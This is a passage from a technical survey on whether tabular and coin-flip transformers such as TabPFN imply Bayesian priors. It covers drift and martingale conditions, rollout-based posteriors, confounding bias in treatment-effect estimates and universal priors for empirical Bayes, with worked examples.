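Researchers built the networks in the earlier sections as experiments and could compute the correct posterior for most of them. TabPFN, which people use on their own data, is a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others, such as a diagnosis from a patient's test results. Nobody can compute the correct posterior for its simulator, so there is nothing to compare its rollouts with. Researchers can still test whether TabPFN has an implied prior at all, which requires its predictions to settle to a limit as it generates data.

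### Training on synthetic tables

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network, or PFN, a type of network that Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022. At each training step, a simulator draws a latent task and uses it to generate a table whose rows each have features and a label. The network receives some labelled rows, called the context, and the features of one more row, called the query, and outputs a distribution over the query's label. Training lowers the log loss on that label. If the label is a number, the network predicts a probability for each of several bins that divide the label's range. After training on millions of such tables, the weights stay fixed, and a user can supply a real table as the context and get predictions without further training.

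TabPFN's latent task is a whole mechanism for producing tables. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original simulator drew half of its tables from structural causal models and half from random neural networks. A structural causal model is a graph of variables in which each variable is a function of the ones pointing to it, plus noise. The simulator randomly picks the graph, the functions and the variable that serves as the label.

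Running this program draws a table from the generating prior, but no formula gives the probability of a particular table, so we can't apply Bayes' rule to find the correct posterior or measure the network's excess log loss exactly. Sampling the prior also requires the simulator, and Kobialka and colleagues note that many PFNs are not open-source.

The published tests used older versions of TabPFN. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *TabMGP*, tested version 2, and Fortini and colleagues tested version 2.5. The newest version that Kobialka and colleagues cite, in October 2026, is TabPFN-3. Ng and colleagues chose version 2 checkpoints trained only on synthetic tables, and say that later ones have been fine-tuned on real datasets. For a fine-tuned checkpoint, the simulator is only part of the generating prior.

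### A rollout needs features from somewhere

Each new row in a table needs features and a label, but TabPFN predicts only the label. Ng and colleagues draw the features of each new row at random from the rows so far, then sample the label from TabPFN. TabPFN and the source of features therefore together define the distribution of the rollout.

The choice of features can change the answer even when the labels are certain. Suppose the label is exactly $x^2$ and we want the slope of the best-fitting straight line. The slope is 1 if the features are uniform between 0 and 1, but 3 if they are uniform between 1 and 2. TabPFN therefore has no single distribution over slopes until someone specifies the feature distribution.

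TabPFN also can't start from an empty prompt, because it needs at least one labelled row. Like the Bayesian bootstrap, it can give a posterior once it has some data, but not a prior. One could draw the first row from the simulator and let TabPFN continue, but the resulting prior would be partly the simulator's.

Computing time is another obstacle. TabPFN reprocesses the whole table for every new row, so the computation for a rollout grows with the cube of its length. Ng and colleagues needed about 70 seconds for one posterior draw with categorical labels and 200 seconds with numerical ones. They used a hundred draws, which would take about two hours and five and a half hours, respectively, if run one after another.

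TabPFN does pass half of the exact test for exchangeability by design, because its prediction depends on which rows are in the context but not on their order. Passing that half is not enough, since the coin rule shrunk 1% toward one half also passed it but failed the other half.

### When predictions settle

Several conditions weaker than exchangeability are enough for a limit to exist, and all of them restrict the drift. Let $P_k$ be the predicted probability of some event after $k$ observations, let $\Delta_k=P_k-P_{k-1}$ be the latest update, and let the drift $b_k$ be the average of $\Delta_k$ over the predictor's own distribution for the $k$th observation.

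| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exchangeable | Reordering the observations never changes their probability |
| Martingale | $b_k=0$ at every step, for every event |
| Almost conditionally identically distributed | At each step, one bound $\xi_k$ covers the drift $\lvert b_k\rvert$ of every event, and with probability one $\sum_k \xi_k$ is finite |
| Quasi-martingale | For each event, $\sum_k \mathbb{E}\lvert b_k\rvert$ is finite |
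| Signed | For each event, the remaining drift $\sum_{k>n} b_k$ goes to zero with probability one |

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which implies the other three. The signed condition is the weakest, because upward and downward drifts can cancel in its sum. Fortini and colleagues introduced it in the current version of their paper. The first version, *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN* (February 2026), used the quasi-martingale condition. For tables, their convergence theorems also require technical assumptions, such as a bounded label.

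Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether either the third or the fourth condition implies the other. Under the definitions in the table, neither does in general. The total drift could be finite in every rollout but have an infinite average across rollouts, which would satisfy the third condition but not the fourth. A rule for a continuous label could satisfy the fourth but not the third by repeatedly shifting 10% of its probability within an ever narrower interval. The shifts would eventually stop affecting any fixed threshold, but a bound covering all events at once would never fall below 0.1. For coin flips there is only one event to track, so every quasi-martingale also meets the third condition.

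The three weaker conditions guarantee that a limit exists, but the limit may depend little on the early predictions. For example, the shrunk coin rule is a quasi-martingale whose expected drift adds up to about 0.25 over an infinite rollout. That is enough to bring every rollout to one half, whatever the predictions were after 450 flips. The martingale property prevents this because it makes each prediction equal the average of the possible limits. Under the weaker conditions, a prediction can differ from that average by as much as the drift still to come.

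### Measuring the drift

Ng and colleagues tested whether TabPFN is almost conditionally identically distributed. They started from 100 rows with two features and a yes-or-no label, then used TabPFN to generate up to 1,000 more labels. To keep the calculation manageable, they gave every new row the same features, and they repeated the test for ten choices of those features. They computed the size of the drift at every twentieth row and estimated its running total from these values.

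The total of the absolute drifts should have levelled off, but it did not clearly do so. The paper does not conclude that TabPFN fails the condition, because beyond about 1,000 rows the drift was smaller than the network's numerical precision. Rounding errors have random signs and would tend to cancel in an ordinary sum, but they accumulate here because the test adds up absolute values. An error of 0.000001 per row would make the total grow without limit even if the true drift were zero.

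Fortini and colleagues report that their test of the quasi-martingale conditions on TabPFN was inconclusive because the drift was too small to detect above the sampling noise. As a rough illustration, after 1,000 observations a single update might change a prediction by 0.0005, while the drift might be 0.000002, roughly the average they measured in a coin transformer. Estimating that drift by sampling the next row would take 62,500 samples just to reduce the random error to the size of the drift. They did not test their weaker signed condition on TabPFN because sampling noise causes the same problem there.

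Fortini and colleagues had no such noise with their two coin transformers, trained for 600 and 50,000 steps. They generated 16 rollouts of 10,001 flips from each and fitted a power law to the average size of the drift. If the drift shrinks as $k^{-\beta}$, its sum is finite only when $\beta$ exceeds 1. The fitted $\beta$ was 1.16 for the shorter training and 1.11 for the longer, so both networks appear to meet the quasi-martingale condition for a limit. To check the procedure, they ran it on versions of Laplace's rule with artificial drift, and it recovered the known exponents to within 0.03.

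This is the best evidence so far that a trained transformer's predictions settle, though it covers two very small networks. The fit used flips 10 to 2,000 and the training sequences had 1,024 flips, so any claim about infinite rollouts is an extrapolation. The margin is also small. The shrunk coin rule has an exponent of 1.01, and its limit does not usefully describe its predictions.

### Why an exact Bayesian predictor can drift

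In their test, Ng and colleagues gave every new row the same features. Kobialka and colleagues show that this can create drift even in a perfect predictor. This happens because features and labels come from the same causal graph in TabPFN's generating prior, so the features alone carry some information about how the labels arise.

They call a prior separable if it draws the distribution of the features independently of the rule that links labels to features. Otherwise, the query's features are evidence about the latent task before anyone sees the query's label. There are then two different posterior predictive distributions. Write $p$ for a latent task, $d$ for the context and $x$ for the query's features:

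$$\pi(y\mid x,d)=\int p(y\mid x)\,d\Pi(p\mid d,x),\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x,d)=\int p(y\mid x)\,d\Pi(p\mid d).$$

The query-updated predictive uses the query's features $x$ to revise the posterior over tasks, while the context-updated predictive does not. Kobialka and colleagues prove that training leads to the query-updated predictive, although earlier work on PFNs assumed it leads to the context-updated one. This is because the training loss compares predictions with labels from tables in which the task also produced the query's features.

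A small example shows the difference. Suppose that, given the context, two tasks are equally likely. In task A, 10% of feature values are positive and every row has label 1 with probability 0.2, whatever its features. In task B, 90% of feature values are positive and every row has label 1 with probability 0.8. For a query with a positive feature, the context-updated predictive is the plain average, 0.5. But a positive feature is nine times as likely under B, so the query-updated predictive is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. In general, the difference between the two is

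$$\pi-\bar\pi=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(p(y\mid x),\,p(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}[p(x)]},$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the posterior given the context. Here it is 0.12/0.5 = 0.24.

Suppose we test this predictor for drift the way one would test TabPFN, by adding a row with a positive feature and sampling its label from the prediction of 0.74. If the label is 1, the prediction for the original query rises to 0.798. If it is 0, the prediction still rises, to 0.772, because the new row's positive feature favours B more than its label favours A. The average is 0.791, a drift of 0.051, although the predictor is exactly Bayesian. The drift occurs because the predictor updates on the positive feature as if the task had generated it, although the tester chose it.

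If the test keeps adding positive rows, every rollout converges to certainty about task B and a prediction of 0.80. But the correct posterior, given the query, still leaves a 10% chance of task A, under which the probability is 0.2. So rollouts with fixed features would show no uncertainty about a quantity that is uncertain. The drift in this example adds up to only 0.06, so the predictor would fail a martingale test but meet all three weaker conditions. Separability could explain why TabPFN isn't a martingale, but not a running total of drift that grew without limit.

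Kobialka and colleagues found similar drift when they computed both predictives exactly for a simple prior over clusters, using 2,000 contexts of two rows each. They also trained a small PFN on that prior and confirmed that its predictions followed the query-updated predictive. Measuring its error against the context-updated predictive would have overstated it by a factor of about 95.

TabPFN's prior is unlikely to be separable. Even a simple linear causal model gives a non-separable prior if the label is a randomly chosen variable. Mixing two kinds of simulator, as the original TabPFN did, does too, unless both kinds share a prior over feature distributions or over labelling rules. In real tables, the features do seem to carry information about the labelling rule. When Kobialka and colleagues trained a network to accept additional unlabelled rows, its accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage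 points on a benchmark of real datasets.

The difference between the two predictives vanishes for typical queries as the context grows, though Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge that its size in deployed PFNs is unknown. This difference complicates the choice of features when testing TabPFN. With fixed features, the drift is easy to compute but may come from the test itself. Drawing features from existing rows, as Ng and colleagues do in their rollouts, averages the unwanted drifts but doesn't guarantee that they cancel, and it reintroduces sampling noise.

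### Posteriors without a certificate

Ng and colleagues used TabPFN's rollouts anyway. They point out that the known conditions for a limit are sufficient but not necessary, and they checked the output instead. Their method, TabMGP, generates 500 additional rows, fits a linear or logistic regression to the completed table, and uses the coefficients as one posterior draw. For each of 30 setups, they tracked the average distance between these coefficients and those fitted to the observed rows alone. This distance levelled off within 500 generated rows in most setups and by 1,000 in the slower ones.

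A plateau is weak evidence that a limit exists, because drift as slow as that of the shrunk coin rule looks flat over any rollout of practical length.

They then measured coverage, the share of repeated datasets in which a 95% credible set contains the true coefficients. For the real datasets, they drew small samples from each full dataset and treated the coefficients fitted to the full dataset as the true ones. They repeated each setup 100 times.

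| Setups | Number | TabMGP coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, simulated data | 7 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Linear regression, real data | 9 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Logistic regression, simulated data | 4 | 0.78 to 0.91 |
| Logistic regression, real data | 10 | 0.87 to 1.00 |

TabMGP's credible sets reached the target coverage in 22 of the 30 setups. They were often smaller than those of competing methods, so the good coverage didn't come only from making the sets large. The Bayesian bootstrap, which resamples whole rows and needs no network, covered the truth only 46% to 66% of the time in the simulated linear setups, which had 20 rows each. TabMGP failed most clearly in the four simulated logistic setups.

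These results are a good reason to use TabMGP on similar data, but they don't establish that TabPFN has an implied prior. Coverage measures how often a posterior's credible sets contain the true value. The 95% credible sets of an exact Bayesian posterior have 95% coverage on average over tasks drawn from its own prior, but may have much lower coverage on a particular task. A procedure with no prior can have exactly 95% coverage.

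Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, took the opposite course. They cite the finding by Falck and colleagues that modern transformers depart substantially from the martingale property, and they use TabPFN only once. Its prediction for a query $x$ is the starting distribution. They then sample a label from it, move the distribution a little toward that label, and repeat, always at the same $x$. The update uses a Gaussian copula, a formula that spreads each new label's influence over nearby values:

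$$P_k(y)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{k-1}(y)+\alpha\,H\big(P_{k-1}(y),\,P_{k-1}(y_k)\big),$$

where $P_k(y)$ is the probability that the label is at most $y$, $y_k$ is the sampled label, $H$ is close to a step at $y_k$, and the step size $\alpha$ shrinks as the rollout proceeds. These updates have the martingale property exactly, so the limit exists. They are also fast, because the network runs only once.

The posterior, however, comes from a hybrid rule that combines the PFN's first prediction with copula updates, and Nagler and Rügamer say that its implicit prior depends on both. It depends strongly on the updates because their step sizes determine how widely the limits spread. A formula sets these step sizes from the number of rows and features. With 200 rows, the first step has $\alpha=0.016$ for one feature and $\alpha=0.054$ for ten, before a correction for stopping early. If TabPFN gave the same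 prediction for two such tables, their posteriors would therefore have very different widths. Nagler and Rügamer have a statistical reason for this, since learning a curve is slower in many dimensions, but the width still comes from their formula and not from TabPFN.

### Estimating the posterior variance from past updates

Fortini and colleagues avoid rollouts. They estimate how far TabPFN's predictions still have to move from how much they have moved so far. If the drift is negligible, successive updates are uncorrelated, and the variance of all the future movement is the sum of the variances of the future updates. Suppose the updates shrink in proportion to $1/k$, so that $k^2\Delta_k^2$ has a stable average $V$. The sum of $V/k^2$ over all $k>n$ is then about $V/n$. Their central limit theorem gives conditions under which the posterior for the limiting prediction $\tilde P$ is approximately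 normal with this variance:

$$\tilde P \mid \text{data} \;\approx\; \mathcal N\!\left(P_n,\ \frac{V_n}{n}\right),\qquad V_n=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^2\Delta_k^2 .$$

With Laplace's rule and the flips heads, tails, heads, heads, the calculation is as follows.

| $k$ | Flip | Prediction before | Prediction after | $\Delta_k$ | $k^2\Delta_k^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.028 |
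| 2 | Tails | 0.667 | 0.500 | −0.167 | 0.111 |
| 3 | Heads | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 4 | Heads | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

The last column sums to 0.300, so $V_4=0.075$ and the estimated variance is 0.075/4 = 0.019. The posterior is then roughly normal with mean 0.667 and standard deviation 0.137. The exact posterior, Beta(4,2), has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.178, so the estimated standard deviation after four flips is 23% too small. The error shrinks with more data because $k^2\Delta_k^2$ approaches the squared prediction error, which averages $\theta(1-\theta)$ for a coin of bias $\theta$. The estimated variance is then close to $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, as is the exact posterior variance.

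The estimate depends on the order of the data even though the posterior doesn't. The same four flips in the order heads, heads, heads, tails give 0.151 instead of 0.137. For TabPFN, Fortini and colleagues shuffle the rows before they compute the updates. They also start the sum at the second row, because TabPFN has no prediction before the first row.

The formula uses only the size of the updates, so it can't account for drift. After 450 flips with 90 heads, the shrunk coin rule predicts 0.204 and the formula would give a standard deviation of about 0.02, although the rule's actual limit is 0.5. The theorem therefore requires both that the predictions converge and that the remaining drift become small compared with $1/\sqrt n$.

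In the first version of the paper, this meant that $\sum_k\sqrt k\,\mathbb{E}|b_k|$ had to be finite, which requires the drift exponent $\beta$ to exceed 1.5. Both coin transformers fail this condition, with exponents near 1.1. The signed version needs only $\beta>1$, provided that the drifts have roughly random signs and mostly cancel. The shrunk rule doesn't meet that proviso, because its drift always points toward one half.

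Fortini and colleagues judged the signed conditions by eye from plots of the 16 rollouts, and found both transformers consistent with them. They describe this as a check for gross violations. The remaining drift can be summed only to the end of the rollout, where the sum would shrink to zero even if the true sum did not, so they limited the plots to the first 5,000 flips. The variance was correct for the network trained longer. The other network was overconfident about lopsided coins. Its variance was 0.3 to 0.5 times the correct value, so its posteriors were about 55% to 70% as wide as they should have been.

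On TabPFN, they could check only coverage. For each case, they simulated 50 tables with ten features and built 95% bands for the probability that the label falls below a given threshold. The table below shows their results for TabPFN and for Nagler and Rügamer's hybrid on three kinds of data. "Whole band" is the share of simulated tables in which the band contained the true values at every tested point.

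| Data | Rows | Coverage at single points | Width | Whole band | Hybrid: coverage at single points | Hybrid: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dependent | 200 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Dependent | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Poisson counts | 200 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
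| Poisson counts | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 rows, Fortini and colleagues' bands cover the truth at least as often as they should, and on the linear and dependent data they are about half as wide as the hybrid's. On count data, the hybrid's bands narrow to almost zero width around the wrong values, which Fortini and colleagues attribute to the Gaussian copula. With 200 rows, their own bands have poor whole-band coverage on dependent data and counts.

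The band widths give some reason to doubt that TabPFN meets the theorem's assumptions. If $V_n$ had settled, five times as many rows would make the bands $\sqrt5$, or 2.2, times narrower. They became 1.6 times narrower on linear data, 1.3 times narrower on dependent data, and wider on counts. So the updates were shrinking more slowly than $1/k$. Fortini and colleagues say they assumed the $1/k$ rate for TabPFN because they could not estimate the true one reliably.

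The method also reports oddly little uncertainty about class probabilities far from the data. In two classification problems with clustered points, TabPFN predicted roughly equal probabilities for every class in regions with no nearby rows, and adding rows elsewhere hardly changed these predictions. Small updates produce a small estimated variance. TabPFN's implied prior might have that little uncertainty about empty regions, or the network might be outputting a default prediction that would change once rows appeared nearby. Past updates can't distinguish these explanations, since both produce the same small changes.

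## When the generating prior is wrong about the world: a fair coin and a confounded treatment

A predictor can match its generating prior exactly and still predict badly, because the data may come from a task that the simulator never draws. Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, gives a minimal example in an undated note, *A Research Question*. A simulator picks one of two coins, with biases 1/3 and 2/3, with equal probability, and a network is trained on the flips. What will the network predict when it is shown flips of a fair coin?

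### A fair coin between two biased ones

For an exact Bayesian predictor, the answer depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each head is twice as likely under the 2/3 coin as under the 1/3 coin, and each tail is half as likely. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior odds in favour of the 2/3 coin are therefore

$$\frac{(2/3)^h(1/3)^t}{(1/3)^h(2/3)^t}=2^{\,h-t}.$$

Writing $d$ for $h-t$, the predicted probability of heads is

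$$\frac13\left(1+\frac{2^d}{1+2^d}\right).$$

When heads and tails are level, the predicted probability of heads is 1/2, which is correct. A lead of three heads raises it to 0.63, and a lead of ten to 0.666. A fair coin often produces such leads. The average lead, for either side, is 8 after 100 flips and 25 after 1,000, so most of the time the predictor puts nearly all its probability on one of the two biased coins. The prediction swings between 2/3 and 1/3 whenever the lead changes sides, which happens about 12 times on average in 1,000 flips, at longer and longer intervals.

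On a fair coin, a prediction of 1/3 or 2/3 has an expected log loss $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac98$, or 0.059 nats, higher per flip than a prediction of 1/2. The average excess loss approaches this figure in the long run. It is lower over the first 1,000 flips, for a total of about 51 nats, because predictions are closer to 1/2 when the counts of heads and tails are nearly equal. Laplace's rule, whose uniform prior includes coins close to fair, would have a total excess loss of only 2.7 nats over the same flips.

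Huszár points out that keeping equal weight on the two coins would give the right prediction at every flip. Bayes' rule instead changes those weights after each flip, because under the prior a single coin produced the whole sequence. He describes the posterior as contracting to the coin that fits best, but for a fair coin the two fit equally well in the long run, so the posterior keeps shifting between them.

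As with the pocket coins earlier, a network that agrees exactly with the generating prior would therefore do worse here than an undertrained one whose predictions stayed closer to 1/2.

### Histories that training almost never produces

It is less clear that a trained network would follow the exact predictor on a long sequence of fair flips. The simulator produces an exactly balanced sequence of $n$ flips with probability

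$$\binom{n}{n/2}\left(\frac29\right)^{n/2},$$

which is 0.0002 for 100 flips and $7\times10^{-28}$ for 1,000. A training run of 12.8 million sequences, like the one Aswadi and colleagues used for their coin network, would include about 2,800 balanced sequences of 100 flips, but almost certainly none of 1,000. Near-balanced sequences are hardly more common. A fair coin usually gives between 468 and 532 heads in 1,000 flips, and the simulator produces a count in that range with probability of about $10^{-18}$.

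The network could predict anything after such a history without measurably raising its training loss. Huszár calls its behaviour non-identifiable, meaning that the training distribution doesn't determine it. The network might follow Bayes' rule, do better than Bayes' rule, or output nonsense.

In a closely related experiment, Feder and Urbanke trained a two-layer transformer on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, then tested it on a coin with bias 0.4. The exact predictor converges on the 0.2 coin and, by hand calculation, then loses 0.105 nats per flip. The transformer showed the same persistent mismatch over 256 flips. Fewer than one in a trillion of the simulator's sequences would have such an even mix of heads and tails, so the network was following Bayes' rule on histories far outside its training data.

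In another test, the coin's probability of heads changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. An exact predictor should favor the 0.2 coin until heads catch up with tails, which takes about another 128 flips. The transformer also adapted slowly, but its loss during the transition was somewhat lower than the exact predictor's. The two coins in the prior fit a fair coin's flips equally well throughout, but this was not true of the flips in either test.

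Other networks have been less predictable. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports that predictions tend to converge to incorrect solutions when the prior excludes the true function, and that networks become less reliable on data outside the prior. In regression, *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found that transformers with near-optimal training loss did not follow Bayesian inference when the tasks changed. This fits the unexplained result of Aswadi and colleagues, whose regression network matched neither reference posterior on unfamiliar prompts. Feder and Urbanke's result is good evidence about small coin networks, but assuming that other networks behave the same way would be risky.

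### Confounding

The two-coin prior excludes the truth. A prior that includes the truth but gives it low probability can also cause lasting errors, as can happen in estimating the effect of a treatment.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups, and doctors mostly treat the severe cases.

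| Patients | Share treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| Severe | 80% | 40% | 30% |

Among treated patients, 48% recover, compared with 62% of untreated patients. The treatment appears to lower recovery by 14 points because the treated patients were already sicker. Severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Comparing patients of equal severity gives the average treatment effect of 10 points, provided that the data record every confounder and that patients of each kind have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated.

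PFNs can make this adjustment. Given a table of patients, a network such as TabPFN predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment, and the average difference estimates the effect. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the generating prior can bias this estimate, a problem it calls prior-induced confounding bias. A simulator that draws the rule for outcomes separately from the rule for treatment will rarely make both depend on the same variables. Strong confounding is then improbable under the prior, and the posterior shrinks the estimated confounding toward zero.

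In the hospital example, severity lowers recovery by 40 points. Suppose shrinkage reduces the estimate of this effect to 36 points. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, so the missing 4 points lower the treated group's recovery by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points relative to the untreated group's. If the model attributes this difference to the treatment, it estimates a treatment effect of 7.6 points instead of 10.

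### Why more data may not remove the bias

For a coin, the influence of a smooth prior fades quickly as flips accumulate. In the treatment example, the latent task includes whole functions of many variables, and the data may never overwhelm the prior. According to Melnychuk and colleagues, the prior's bias doesn't vanish at all under some very general priors over rough functions, and with smooth functions it may vanish more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the rate at which random error shrinks.

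The estimate converges to the truth, but its bias shrinks more slowly than its standard error, which makes the uncertainty estimates unreliable. Suppose the standard error is $1/\sqrt n$ and the bias is $0.1/n^{1/4}$. The hand calculations below show how often a 95% interval would contain the true effect.

| Patients | Bias | Standard error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 94% |
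| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 11% |

Melnychuk and colleagues tested whether PFN simulators make confounding rare. They drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from the priors of TabPFN and two causal networks, CausalPFN and CausalFM. For each dataset, they subtracted the plain difference between treated and untreated outcomes from the true average effect. These gaps were highly concentrated around zero in all three priors, whereas the gap in the hospital example is 24 points, or 0.48 standard deviations of the outcome.

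This is direct evidence about the simulators, although TabPFN's doesn't assign treatments, so that step had to be added. The evidence about the networks is weaker, because nobody can compute how much bias a given prior causes in a PFN's estimate. The concentration is a reason to distrust the intervals, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong on a particular dataset.

### Correcting the posterior

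Melnychuk and colleagues' remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its posterior for the treatment effect. Let $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ be the expected outcomes with and without treatment for a patient with features $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the patient gets the treatment. For each posterior draw of these functions, they average the following quantity over patients, with random weights from the Bayesian bootstrap:

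$$\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)+\frac{a-\pi(x)}{\pi(x)\,(1-\pi(x))}\,\big(y-\mu_a(x)\big),$$

where $a$ is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, and $y$ is the patient's outcome. The last term adds back the prediction errors, with more weight on patients whose treatment was unusual for their features.

Suppose a model of the hospital ignores severity and predicts 48% recovery for every treated patient and 62% for every untreated one. Its uncorrected estimate of the treatment effect is −14 points. Treated mild patients do 32 points better than predicted, and treated severe patients do 8 points worse. The weighting gives mild and severe patients equal influence, so these errors average to 12 points, which are added to the estimate. The errors for untreated patients add another 12, so the corrected estimate equals the true effect of 10 points.

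The correction works if either the outcome model or the treatment model is accurate. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the bias shrinks faster than the random error. A strict Bayesian would ignore $\pi(x)$, because the treatment effect doesn't depend on who gets treated. Melnychuk and colleagues use it to make the intervals reliable in repeated samples.

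The method needs posterior draws of whole functions, while a PFN predicts one patient at a time. If each of 100 patients' effects has a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, the average effect has a standard deviation of 0.01 when the errors are independent and 0.1 when they are perfectly correlated. The separate predictions don't determine which case applies. Melnychuk and colleagues therefore adapted the copula hybrid of Nagler and Rügamer, so their posterior depends partly on the update formula.

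They tested the method on simulated data with a confounding gap of about −0.5 standard deviations. The corrected posteriors were closer than the uncorrected ones to the normal distribution that theory gives for an efficient estimator. The measured product of errors fell as the data grew to about 5,000 rows, then rose. They attribute the rise to TabPFN's poor estimates of treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1.

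They then ran tests on 77 benchmark datasets of 4,802 rows each from a 2016 causal inference competition. The table shows how often a corrected version beat every uncorrected version built on the same network. Temperature is a setting that changes the spread of CausalPFN's output.

| Network for outcomes | Corrected versions among those compared | Closest to the theoretical distribution | Best calibrated |
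|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2 of 4 | 71% | 57% |
| CausalPFN, temperature 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 46% | 69% |
| CausalPFN, temperature 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 60% | 68% |

If the correction made no difference, the corrected versions would win about 50% of the comparisons for TabPFN and 67% for CausalPFN. The correction therefore helped TabPFN, clearly on the first measure and slightly on the second, but did not help CausalPFN. Melnychuk and colleagues suggest that CausalPFN needed less correction because its training data included each simulated patient's outcomes both with and without treatment. They add that confounding in these datasets was about as weak as the PFN priors assume.

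### When a PFN improves with more data

Confounding can bias even an exact posterior. A real PFN also has errors of its own, and *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) analyses which of them shrink as the context grows. Nagler treats the trained network as a fixed formula that turns a table into a prediction. Its variance is how much the prediction changes between random tables from the same source, and its bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth.

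If replacing one of $n$ rows changes the prediction by at most a constant times $n^{-\alpha}$, the prediction's random fluctuations are at most of order $n^{1/2-\alpha}$, so its variance vanishes as $n$ grows when $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2. Attention in a transformer spreads its weight over all the rows, which gives $\alpha=1$ whatever the network learned in training.

For the bias to vanish over a rich class of functions, the prediction must come to depend only on rows close to the query. Attention doesn't ensure this. Suppose that 1% of the rows are close to the query and that each distant row gets 5% of the weight of a close one. The distant rows then receive 83% of the total weight, whether there are a thousand rows or a million.

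Nagler checked the theory on the original TabPFN, which its developers trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows. He simulated 500 datasets with five features and a probability that followed a sine curve. The variance fell in proportion to $1/n$, while the bias fell until about 1,000 rows and then levelled off. When he gave the network only the rows nearest to each query, about 60 out of 10,000, the bias kept falling, but the variance was slightly higher. He tested only one simulated function and an early version of TabPFN, so the bias may level off at a different point in other settings.

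### A prior broad enough for any test prior

A generating prior can work well without closely resembling the world. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a problem in which the latent task is a probability distribution.

Suppose an insurer has last year's claim counts for $n$ drivers, each with their own accident rate, and wants to estimate every driver's rate. A driver with three claims may be dangerous or unlucky, and the best estimate depends on how the rates vary among drivers. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, the best estimate for a driver with $x$ claims is

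$$(x+1)\,\frac{f(x+1)}{f(x)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability that a driver makes $x$ claims. If 10% of drivers make three claims and 4% make four, the estimate for a driver with three is 4 × 0.04/0.10 = 1.6. Statisticians call the general approach empirical Bayes, because one learns the prior over rates from the data.

Cannella and colleagues train on a prior over priors. For each training dataset, the simulator picks a small number of rates uniformly between 0 and a known maximum and gives them random weights. It then draws each driver's rate from this short list and generates the claims. They prove that the exact Bayesian estimator for this simulator has an expected squared error within

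$$C\,\frac{\log^3 n}{n\,(\log\log n)^2}$$

of the best possible for someone who knows the true distribution of rates. The bound holds for every distribution of rates up to the maximum, including smooth ones that the simulator never draws. It is within a factor of about $\log n$ of the lowest worst-case error any method could achieve.

The key condition is that the prior gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of every possible truth, where closeness is measured between distributions of the observable counts. Poisson noise blurs the rates so much that a short list of rates can produce almost exactly the same distribution of counts as a smooth distribution of rates. The two-coin prior fails this condition badly, since neither coin produces sequences like a fair coin's.

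The theorem concerns the exact estimator, which a network has to approximate. The proof requires a number of training datasets that grows faster than any power of $n$. In practice, a transformer trained on datasets of 512 counts, with ten rates per dataset, did better than a strong conventional method on two families of test priors that it had not trained on. The earlier experiments in *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* (2025) also support training on a broader range of priors. When tested on one of two families of priors, a network trained on a mixture of both had an error at most 0.013 higher than a network trained only on that family. A network trained only on the other family had an error about 0.9 to 1.1 higher than the network trained on the mixture.

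This favourable result doesn't carry over to treatment effects. It requires a known maximum rate and truly Poisson counts. It also bounds squared error, not interval coverage, which confounding spoils through a small, slowly shrinking bias.

### Tempered posteriors beyond the trained length

Cannella and colleagues also explain what their networks do with longer datasets than they trained on. Their transformers have no information about position, so each output depends only on that driver's count and on the proportions of the different counts in the dataset. Repeating the whole dataset would leave every estimate unchanged. A network trained on $n$ observations therefore handles $n_{\text{test}}$ of them as if there were only $n$. In Bayesian terms it uses a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below one:

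$$\text{posterior}\;\propto\;\text{prior}\times\text{likelihood}^{\,n/n_{\text{test}}}.$$

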